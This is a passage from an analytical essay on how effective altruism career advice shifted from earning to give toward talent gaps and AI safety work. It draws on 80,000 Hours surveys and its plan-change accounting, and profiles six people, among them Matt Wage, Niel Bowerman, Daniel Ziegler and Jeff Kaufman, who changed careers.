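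Critics doubted that donations could make up for the harm done by some parts of finance. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford quotes Allen, who claimed to have spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Allen asked how much everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to give to undo the damage, and answered, "More than they have ever made." MacAskill could reply that a single trader who stayed away would have changed nothing. But if everyone in an industry reasons like this, nobody is responsible for harm that they cause together. Pete Mills objected more broadly in the Oxford Left Review that lucrative careers keep an unjust system going. MacAskill accepted that his argument worked only because the rich kept their wealth, and said this was the situation he wanted to change. His example was Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated to pay for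 Karl Marx's research.

Other objections concerned Sophie herself. She might burn out, fail to get the job, or come to share her colleagues' values and keep the money. MacAskill suggested that she join a community of like-minded people, announce her plans publicly or even sign a legally binding deed. She could also try the job for a year or two. He agreed that these risks lowered her expected donations. If half of people like her stopped donating straight away, his factor of 40 would fall to 20, and the factor of four for someone with an offer from the best charity would fall to two.

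The forum post *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* disputed the replaceability argument and the assumption of very high earnings. MacAskill admitted that reliable figures were hard to find, and that median earnings in lucrative careers might well be less than three times those in charities. A few people at the top of finance pull the average up, so a graduate who expects the average will probably earn less.

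MacAskill did not discuss the possibility of a donor committing fraud. 80,000 Hours presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give until his exchange, FTX, collapsed. It later wrote in *Our mistakes* that it deeply regretted doing so.

### The turn of 2015

In July 2015 MacAskill polled the 80,000 Hours team, including himself, on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers ranged from 10% to 20%. In 80,000 Hours' *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015), he recommended politics, research, entrepreneurship and work for socially valuable organisations to most of the other graduates.

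He gave several reasons. The movement's organisations reported a greater shortage of people than of money. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years, and someone would have to spend that money well. AI safety, an extremely niche field two years earlier, now had Musk and Open Philanthropy as donors.

MacAskill also regretted how he had presented earning to give. 80,000 Hours had led with it as a marketing strategy and had not pushed back when journalists focused on it, because it was simple and controversial. He denied that anyone had meant to mislead people, and still thought that too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give.

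Todd made the case in more detail that November in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He called a cause "talent constrained" if an extra worker with the right skills would achieve much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. His examples included AI safety, where two research institutes, at Oxford and Cambridge, had recently raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Todd knew of other major donors, some of them billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but could not find enough good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because few people were interested and training them took years.

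In this case, Sophie should take the job. Another $100,000 would be of little use to an institute that could not fill its posts, while a suitable researcher would do work that nobody else was available to do. However, Todd's definition does not quite settle the choice. Sophie could donate two salaries, so she would do more good by working at the institute only if she were worth more than two salaries to it.

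Some people in the movement disagreed. In August, *A large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (Wildeford, 2015) suggested a share of 50%, or perhaps as high as 80%. According to Todd, the main argument for this range was that a malaria charity can use millions of dollars with only a couple of staff. The two sides partly had different causes in mind. MacAskill accepted that someone who put global poverty first and favoured cash transfers would want more than 10% of people to earn to give. Todd addressed his post only to readers who thought they could do much more good than cash transfers, and he named factory farming as an exception where money was scarcer than people.

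Career advice therefore changed partly because the movement's causes had changed. A movement focused mainly on malaria could use nearly unlimited donations, but one focused mainly on AI needed researchers who did not yet exist. There was still little evidence of a general shortage of people, however. In *Should you switch away from earning to give*, a follow-up to his July post, MacAskill reported that organisations at EA Global had said they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. Only 10% of attendees planned to earn to give in the long term, less than the 15% he had suggested. He also worried about the community depending on one or a few donors.

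### The value of a new employee

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by surveying leaders. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people from 17 organisations and a few independent researchers, mostly collected at a leaders' forum in Oakland, California. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37 respondents, about two thirds of those invited. Four of them worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours.

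The surveys asked leaders how much money they would need today to make up for the loss if a typical recent employee could not work for them or anyone else for three years.

| Employee | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

In 2017 the median junior employee was worth about $83,000 a year, so Sophie would have done slightly more good by donating her $100,000 a year. In 2018 the figure was $150,000, so she would have done more good by taking the job. A senior employee was worth about $1 million a year, more than almost anyone can donate, but few graduates could get a senior job.

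In 2018 the survey also asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one suitable person to the community in each of five roles, but only 18 answered.

| Role | Median |
|---|---|
| AI safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Yudkowsky's institute | $2.5 million |
| Senior US government security official working on AI | $2.5 million |
| AI strategy researcher | $1.4 million |
| China specialist | $1 million |
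| Biosecurity policy researcher | $950,000 |

80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on these figures. Many people probably answered from gut feeling, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. The questions also did not account for what else the donors could do with their money. A leader with a rich donor might name a high price simply because another million dollars would make little difference.

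The leaders surveyed in 2018 were also an unusual group, with only two working on poverty and ten on the long-term future. By their median answers, a dollar given to the movement's Long-Term Future Fund did about 33 times as much good as one given to its global health and development fund. In a 2017 survey of the wider community, 41% had put poverty first. 80,000 Hours suggested that the leaders might have heard better arguments, but also that they might favour counterintuitive causes or hire people who agreed with them. It asked another 13 people, who worked on poverty or animal welfare, and they still rated the Long-Term Future Fund about three times as highly as the global health and development fund, by their median answers. This makes it less likely that the leaders' preference came only from the choice of respondents, though 13 people is a very small sample.

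### Twenty applications and no offer

Organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the previous year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), though they might have been expected to hire as fast as they could if a new employee was worth millions. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) suggested that the estimates might be wrong, that some employees might be far better than others, or that the organisations might find it easy to raise money. Keeping an employee also saves an organisation the trouble of finding a new one, so an employee's value to it differs from an applicant's.

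In early 2019 a young German doctor published a forum post under a pseudonym, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The doctor had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 medical students and had eight scientific publications, but received no offers after applying for 20 positions, mostly in work on the long-term future or the movement itself. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of them were paid. The doctor had heard that the movement desperately needed people, but felt the real message was that it needed capable people, "Not you." One commenter had won a place on an Oxford research programme that had rejected the doctor after 50 hours of work.

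*The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented recent graduates without jobs and disillusioned with the movement. 80,000 Hours had tried to correct the misunderstanding the previous November in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, where Todd admitted that the confusion was "partly our fault". Organisations lacked specific skills rather than talented people in general.

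Todd also pointed out that a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire would reject most of them. If each application has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who applies for 20 jobs has about a 36% chance of getting no offers. The doctor's experience was therefore ordinary, but nobody had told readers to expect it.

Todd also reported that a few positions once hard to fill now attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. Like Sophie at her charity, whoever got such a job would achieve little more than the runner-up would have. By MacAskill's original reasoning, a person with high earning power should then have gone back to donating.

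The critics and 80,000 Hours also disagreed about whom the advice was for. In a reply to *Towards better EA career advice*, 80,000 Hours said it could either help a large share of graduates do more good or concentrate on the scarcest skills needed for the most pressing problems, which would probably mean working with fewer people. It admitted that highlighting extremely competitive jobs might demotivate many readers, and said it didn't know how to avoid this.

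### Advice on AI and on climate change

For AI, the rarest skills were technical. A student strong in mathematics could take a doctorate in machine learning and then study how to make AI systems safe. Strong programmers could become research engineers, often without a doctorate, and build and run the experiments. Todd's list also included strategy researchers who could identify the important questions in a field with few agreed methods, and people who could run small research organisations.

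Policy was the other main route. In the 2018 survey, 23 leaders named government and policy experts among the community's greatest needs, more than chose any other skill, but only seven wanted them for their own organisations. Many of the most valuable jobs were therefore in governments, universities and companies. 80,000 Hours later listed not making this clear enough among its mistakes. Earning to give also remained part of the advice. In *Is EA bottlenecked*, agent18, a reader trying to choose a career, found that 80,000 Hours' list of priority paths included quantitative trading in order to donate, alongside AI safety research and AI policy.

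Advice for readers who cared most about climate change shifted over time. MacAskill's argument suggested that they could earn money in almost any industry and fund climate projects. In 2015 Todd listed climate policy and energy as promising areas that the movement had hardly looked into. Karnofsky had told him that the field did not badly need money but was still important for talented people, because the large sums available might give them more to do. Todd cautioned that he had not shown these careers to be high-impact.

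The same large sums lowered climate change's score in the organisation's system. Both views can be right, because a civil servant who improves how 1% of a $1 billion climate budget is spent puts $10 million to better use, even if thousands of other people work on the same problem. The scores compared whole fields, so they did not show whether a particular reader had a chance of getting such a job. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to value five roles, none of them in climate work, so readers could compare the value of an AI researcher with that of a China specialist but not with that of an energy official.

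### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours judged its success by plan changes, which were changes readers said they had made to their career plans because of its advice. It weighted each change by how much good it expected the change to do. A modest change counted as 1 point, a more valuable one as 10, and the most valuable as 100 or more.

A few doubtful cases could distort such a total. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, interviewed some of the people behind the largest plan changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The organisation then reexamined its records and found that five changes rated 100 or more, worth at least 500 points in total, did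 not meet the new standard.

80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It had been too ready to believe readers who credited it with a change, especially if they already knew effective altruists who might have persuaded them anyway. When it had only made a change happen sooner, it had not properly counted the experience the person would have gained in the meantime. Its rating standards had also shifted, so a change rated 10 in one year might have been rated lower in another, which makes yearly totals hard to compare.

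The number of recorded career changes also depended on who filled in the organisation's survey, and newsletter subscribers were much more likely to do so. When 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its home page in 2019, subscriptions fell by about 40% for eight months. That could have lowered the recorded total even if the organisation changed just as many careers as before.

Even a perfect interview about a reader's plans would not show how well someone else would have done the reader's job. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the reader would have gone into AI safety without the advice, and that the runner-up for the job would have done it 90% as well. The advice would then deserve credit for 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, of the work, not counting what the runner-up and the reader would have done in other jobs. If there was no runner-up, it would deserve credit for 50%. The shortage of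 skilled people therefore matters as much as the reader's own account when estimating the value of a plan change.

80,000 Hours also valued results in "donor dollars", roughly what a donor would have to spend to do as much good. In a review document, it treated one donor dollar as about equal to $1 given to the movement's long-term fund. This let donors compare career advice with grants, but anyone who doubted that the fund did much good would have to discount the estimated value of the advice equally.

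Surveys of the community add only a little evidence. In a 2018 survey of leaders, two of the 29 who described how they first came across effective altruism mentioned 80,000 Hours, and eight mentioned Peter Singer. Most had become active between 2008 and 2014, so their answers reveal little about the people who read the AI advice later.

Between about 2017 and 2019, the keenest readers of 80,000 Hours came to think that it cared about hardly anything except AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, they overestimated by a factor of two to five how highly its staff valued AI careers relative to other work on the long-term future. The organisation decided against a blog post saying that most members should not work on AI, because its earlier post about earning to give had put people off more than it intended. It published wider lists of problems and careers instead.

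### The decision to concentrate on AI

Five years later, the impression 80,000 Hours had tried to correct was close to the truth. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced on 20 March 2025 that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. The organisation thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that too few people were working on the risks. It would keep its existing articles online.

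Expecting AGI around 2030 also changes which careers make sense. Someone who began a five-year machine learning doctorate in 2025 would finish just as the period that most worried 80,000 Hours was ending. Work that people could start immediately became more attractive, although someone who thought AGI was decades away would still have good reason to do the doctorate.

In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a young newcomer to the movement accepted that the organisation might be right to focus on AGI but objected that the community had had little say in the decision. About 80% of new podcasts and articles would be about AGI, and the organisation might no longer promote its older work on other causes. Newcomers who had not yet chosen a cause would lose the broad introduction that earlier readers had. Jess Binksmith replied for the organisation that its career guide should still be useful whatever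 cause a reader chose, and that an open focus on AGI would make its views clearer. Another commenter worried that the organisation's credibility would suffer for years if AI progress levelled off.

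## Six people and the careers they chose

Seventeen people voted on the name of the Centre for Effective Altruism in December 2011. Two of them had dropped their original career plans or were about to. Niel Bowerman was working on a doctorate in climate physics at Oxford and had planned to advise governments. Matt Wage was in the last year of a philosophy degree at Princeton and soon went to Wall Street. Four other people have described similar choices: two doctoral students who left for machine learning, a programmer who gave away half his pay, and a diplomat who flew from west Africa to attend a conference.

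### A philosopher on Wall Street

Wage took a class with Peter Singer at Princeton and began to wonder which career would do the most good. Oxford had accepted him for postgraduate study, and his thesis had won a prize as the year's best in the philosophy department, according to a Nicholas Kristof column quoted by the careers site Vault. He joined an arbitrage-trading firm instead. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives* reports that he did so because he would have more to give away than on a professor's salary. In 2013 he donated more than $100,000, about half his pre-tax income.

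He closely resembled MacAskill's Sophie, including the $100,000. Matthews, in *Join Wall Street. Save the world*, quotes his version of the guide dog comparison, in which the $40,000 cost of one dog could cure between 400 and 2,000 people of blindness. That is $20 to $100 per person, a more careful estimate than Ord's single figure.

Wage's donations are easier to value than anything else the six people did. If all $100,000 went to programmes that save a young child's life for about $2,550, the figure in Rethink Priorities' comparison, it would save about 39 children a year. Oxford could give his place to another philosopher, but another trader would probably have kept the money. Wage later helped to choose grants for work on the long-term future, and nobody can calculate the value of those grants in the same way.

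The press mostly described Wage as a student who took a trading job because of an argument he heard in class. He also belonged to the small circle that named the movement, so people around him would notice if he stopped giving. MacAskill had recommended that anyone afraid of losing their ideals in finance keep such people around them.

### Why Bowerman left climate science

Bowerman had made a good start in climate policy, serving on Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team and advising the president's office in the Maldives on climate science. Then he heard the case for earning to give at a Giving What We Can event in Oxford. He immediately rethought his plans, according to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman*. He considered a job in finance for several months before deciding to work for effective altruist organisations.

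Bowerman's known reason for leaving the climate field was that he thought he could do more good by donating, which would be a reason to leave almost any profession. It did not depend on AI mattering more than climate change. The dates fit this too, since he was helping to set up 80,000 Hours several years before it published any ratings of causes, and he had long since left the field when it scored climate change in 2016.

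Bowerman came to AI gradually, through the jobs he took. He co-founded the outreach group at the Centre for Effective Altruism, became assistant director of Bostrom's institute, and joined 80,000 Hours in 2017, where he specialised in AI policy. In a 2019 talk, *Could climate change make Earth uninhabitable for humans?*, he guessed that climate change added less to existential risk than AI or biological threats did, and put it closer to nuclear weapons. He still expected it to cause tens or even hundreds of millions of early deaths, and wanted far steeper cuts in emissions.

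In a later forum discussion he put the chance of warming alone making the Earth uninhabitable within a few centuries at much less than one in 10,000. He thought social collapse and the effect of warming on other risks were larger dangers, and he encouraged people with a background in climate science to study the worst cases if the subject excited them. This ranking helps explain why he stayed in AI, but he published it about eight years after he changed course. By then he had spent most of his working life among people who put AI first. His training made him a better judge of climate risk than most of them, though not of AI risk.

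Bostrom's institute raised an extra £3 million and roughly doubled in size while Bowerman was there, which let it hire researchers on AI and biosecurity. 80,000 Hours credits him with contributing to this, but it is hard to say how much of the money would have come without him. Bowerman, a climate physicist, is now chief executive of 80,000 Hours, which no longer actively investigates climate change. Nobody knows what he might have achieved as an adviser to governments. MacAskill's argument assumes that someone nearly as good would have taken his place, which is more plausible for someone in a junior post than for a scientist whom a president's office already trusted.

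### Two routes to OpenAI

Daniel Ziegler came to AI through effective altruism. He studied computer science at MIT, where he helped to prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. Towards the end of his degree, he was looking for work that would affect the world, and over several years he had become convinced that AI might soon transform it. He tells the rest of his story in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

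Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning although he had hardly any experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He was behind on the technical background and had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference to safety. He had also run his genetic data through an online service, and the results showed a rare heart condition, which he did not yet know was a false alarm.

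Ziegler spent part of the next couple of months helping with a project at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, then decided to become a research engineer. Josh Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had drawn up a list of about 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two a day, and Ziegler rebuilt a handful of the systems the papers described, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. He kept this up for six weeks. OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute both offered him a job, and he chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach.

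The team wanted to give programs goals that people find hard to write down. In one experiment, people watched two clips of a simulated hopping leg and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The program learned to do a backflip after a few hundred choices. Ziegler and his colleagues were trying to apply the same idea to language. He spent three years at OpenAI working on this method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and on the language model GPT-3, according to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*. He then spent two years at the safety group Redwood Research. After that he led research on AI agents at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and he has since left.

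Of the six, Ziegler worked on the technology that has spread furthest, and people disagree about whether it did good. Companies now train their chatbots on human judgements, so he was right that this research would matter. This training makes models behave better, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. GPT-3, which he also worked on, was simply an advance in what AI could do. Someone who thinks the companies are racing too fast could count part of his work as harm. His share of the credit is also uncertain, because others had developed the method before he arrived and OpenAI would have hired another engineer. But the safety team had only about six people, so one good engineer was a large addition.

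Catherine Olsson, who appeared on the same episode, took a job in AI before she became concerned about its long-term effects. She had spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. She expected to do data science for a company she didn't care about. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, to ask about jobs. He was hiring software engineers. She freely admitted that machine learning offered prestige and high pay, and some of her friends were worried about its long-term effects. At OpenAI she was struck by how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her career in that direction.

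By 2018 she was at Google Brain, studying how tiny changes to an image can make a program mislabel it. She thought real attackers were very unlikely to use this method, but that studying it was good practice for making systems learn what people intend. She also wrote a step-by-step guide for others who wanted to move into machine learning. The guide could matter more than her own experiments if even a few readers followed it successfully.

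Olsson disliked hearing people say they wanted a career in "AI safety", because the phrase covers several unrelated kinds of work. Yudkowsky's institute was proving theorems about decision-making, Ziegler's team was collecting human feedback, and hers was testing image classifiers. Someone very good at one of these could be bad at another. 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk as a single problem, so readers couldn't tell from the ranking which of these jobs, if any, would suit them.

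### Kaufman asks the researchers

Jeff Kaufman, who spoke up for work on global poverty at the 2015 conference, had followed the movement's early advice about as closely as anyone. In nearly five years as a programmer at Google he donated over half a million dollars, and by the end he was giving away half his income. In January 2017 he left for Wave, a company building a mobile money system in a low-income country. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* (2017), he roughly estimated that this would do over twice as much good as his donations, even with a 50% chance of failure. He also suspected that the movement's new wealth had made an extra donation less valuable, possibly by a factor of five.

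Wave laid Kaufman off in June because it no longer wanted engineers in America building a system for East Africa. *What's Next?* (2017) lists what he needed from his next job. He had a family to support, wanted to stay in Boston, preferred to sit in the same room as his colleagues, and hoped to work about 45 hours a week. Working on AI was one of several options.

Kaufman didn't know what to make of AI risk. As he explained in *Looking into AI Risk*, many people he respected now thought it was the best thing for effective altruists to work on, while none of his many friends in machine learning thought it was worth working on yet. He knew both groups and could follow the technical arguments reasonably well. He might be able to redirect people who were about to enter the field if the risk turned out to be overrated, or persuade some of his friends to join them if it didn't. Nearly everything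 on his first reading list was by people who already took the risk seriously, so he asked readers to send him articles by experts who did not.

In the opening post of *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Jeff Kaufman set aside about a month for the work and said he had applied to the movement for a grant. He talked to Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and to Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University who thought work on long-term AI risk was of no use. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records Littman's reasons. He expected machines as clever as people to arrive eventually, but only after many more breakthroughs. Deep learning had turned out to be more brittle than he expected, and the published results he tried to reproduce often depended on having a whole set of parameters in just the right range. He thought nobody could usefully prepare for AGI without knowing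 what it would look like. He also complained that people who worried about AI risk built consistent theories but never tested them, so nobody could tell whether they were making progress.

Kaufman reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) that most machine learning researchers seemed to hold a similar view. Others thought that AGI might come soon from systems like the existing ones, and that improving those systems was therefore urgent. He guessed that the two sides disagreed mainly about how far off AGI was. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he said this guess had been wrong. He was also learning less each day and not enjoying himself. The work was isolated, and it required a kind of thinking he liked only in moderation. He withdrew his grant application after reaching the phone interview stage.

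In August he announced in *Rejoining Google* (2017) that he was returning to his old employer and would again give away half his income. He published his verdict in September, in the closing post of *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017). He was not convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. Very able researchers confidently asserted things that other very able researchers found absurd, and he thought that settling the question would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

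Kaufman thanked 15 people by name, including Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky had relied on the judgement of these two friends, among others, a year earlier when he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Kaufman also sought out sceptical professors, and came away thinking AGI was still pretty far off. The two views are largely compatible, since a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years leaves a 90% chance that it takes longer. Karnofsky and Kaufman made different decisions partly because Karnofsky had a large fund to spend on neglected problems, while Kaufman was deciding how to use his only career.

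Kaufman saw little promise in the theoretical research at Yudkowsky's institute. He preferred work on making current systems safer, though he thought this would be moderately more efficient to do later and that the main reason to start early was to build up the field. One of his examples was the research on human feedback that Ziegler joined the following year. Human feedback became a standard part of training commercial chatbots within about five years, so Kaufman was probably wrong that this research could wait. Deep learning has also gone much further than the brittle systems Littman described, but Littman could still reply that people learn little from managing a chatbot about how to manage a machine far more capable than they are.

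Kaufman eventually moved to work on existential risk, though not from AI. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) lists the steps by date, beginning with a conversation among friends on the last weekend of March 2022. One of the friends, who worked at 80,000 Hours, emailed him two days later to get him thinking about biology, where he might find useful in-person work in Boston. By 4 June he had decided to join a project that looks for new pandemics by sequencing genetic material in sewage.

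He had long objected to work on existential risk mainly because people couldn't tell whether they were making progress. He now thought they could in several areas, including pandemics. He also thought his donations mattered less because the movement had much more money. Some of that money came from FTX, which collapsed five months after he started his new job, so the second reason soon looked much weaker than the first.

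### A diplomat at the 2017 conference

Abi Olvera read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* while on a diplomatic posting in west Africa. Some months later she flew to California for the movement's 2017 conference. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) remembers being bewildered by how little people cared about the global poor, and finding in the movement's questions something she had been missing. She wanted to know how many people a project helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, and whether it would happen anyway.

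By 2023 she was tracking which countries had rules on AI. She presents AI safety as a product of the same reasoning that led others to malaria nets. She also had government experience, which the movement's leaders named in 2018 as one of its greatest needs. It is unclear what she gave up by making the change, or what came of the tracking. Such work can contribute to a law, but the people who write laws rarely record where they got their ideas.

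Olvera was also writing nine years after the flight, when the Trump administration was attacking the movement and she wanted to show that most members were not "doomers". Her list of the movement's achievements began with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell and included testing sewage for new diseases, the work Kaufman had chosen. She called the people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity a loud minority, and suspected that more of them privately thought the chance was smaller but projected certainty to spur others to act. Defending the movement gave her a reason to stress the questions that first attracted her to it, though that doesn't mean she remembers them wrongly.

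### Argument, friends, money and fit

The argument about donating changed people's plans fastest. Wage and Bowerman both met it as students. It has few steps, and a person can quickly check most of the arithmetic. The argument about AI worked more slowly. Ziegler came to accept it over several years, and Olsson considered it seriously only after she had the job. Kaufman, who investigated it most systematically, spent most of a month on it and was the one left undecided, although one case can't show whether investigation makes people more sceptical. When Ziegler explained his choice in the podcast interview, he talked about AI having a huge effect in the not-so-distant future, not about Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

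Friends had at least as much influence on what happened next. Olsson got her job after messaging an acquaintance, and Ziegler prepared for his interview with a housemate. Kaufman looked into AI because his friends disagreed about it, and left Google five years later after a conversation with other friends. Even Olvera, who found the movement in a book, crossed an ocean to meet the people in it. This doesn't make their reasons bad, but someone equally persuaded without such friends might never have heard about the same jobs.

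The funders largely decided which jobs existed. By the time Ziegler applied, Open Philanthropy had promised large sums to both OpenAI and Yudkowsky's institute, the two places that offered him a job. A student with the same convictions in 2012 would have found hardly any such jobs. The funders' wealth was also why Kaufman twice moved away from donating, in January 2017 and again in 2022.

Personal fit mattered more than the 80,000 Hours scoring system allowed for. Even with the full four points for fit, climate change still did not score above AI. Kaufman treated his preferences more like requirements. He didn't want to move his family or work alone, and he would consider a job that required either only if it was exceptional. Olsson had already given up a doctorate for a similar reason. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*, Kaufman's estimate favoured Wave by more than two to one, but he was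 out of work within six months because he wouldn't move to Africa. He later wrote that he would have to think through his next big decision much more carefully.

### The people who are missing

Readers know about Ziegler's six weeks of preparation because the preparation worked. If 80,000 Hours interviews people who got the job, readers can't tell from those interviews whether 80% of those who try succeed or only 2%. The German doctor who applied for 20 positions and got none wrote about it under a pseudonym. Another forum member who tried to move into AI governance kept hearing from officials and doctoral students that they sounded well qualified, but struggled even to get an interview. Some failures like these go unreported, since few people enjoy publishing their rejections.

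80,000 Hours also had a practical reason to look for successes. Wiblin and Harris opened the episode with an appeal to listeners whose plans the organisation had changed. Wiblin said that its donors needed to know about them, and that 80,000 Hours wouldn't exist without those stories. The episode suggested that many others could repeat Ziegler's quick move, but before his six weeks he had already spent about five years in computer science, and had two degrees from MIT and research good enough to get him into Stanford.

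The others were not typical either. They came from Princeton, Oxford, Google or the diplomatic service, and most were in a position to take a risk. Wage could go back to philosophy if he hated trading, and Ziegler had only gone on leave from Stanford. A nurse with a mortgage might find the same arguments just as convincing but be unable to act on them.

Kaufman's posts are the best evidence of the six because he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out. They include a theory he had to withdraw and a job that lasted less than six months, the kind of details that people looking back from a successful career tend to leave out or present as steps on the way. His record is still incomplete, because one of the people he interviewed spent a long time correcting the notes with him and then decided against publishing them in any form, as he mentions in *Superintelligence Risk Project*.

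His case also doesn't show how many others considered working on AI risk and decided against it. Most people who decide not to change careers have no reason to announce it, so a climate scientist who heard the same talk as Bowerman in Oxford, considered it and went back to the laboratory would probably not appear in a profile or podcast. To find out how often the arguments changed careers, someone would have to start from a complete list, such as everyone who attended the 2017 conference, and ask each of them ten years later what they had done.
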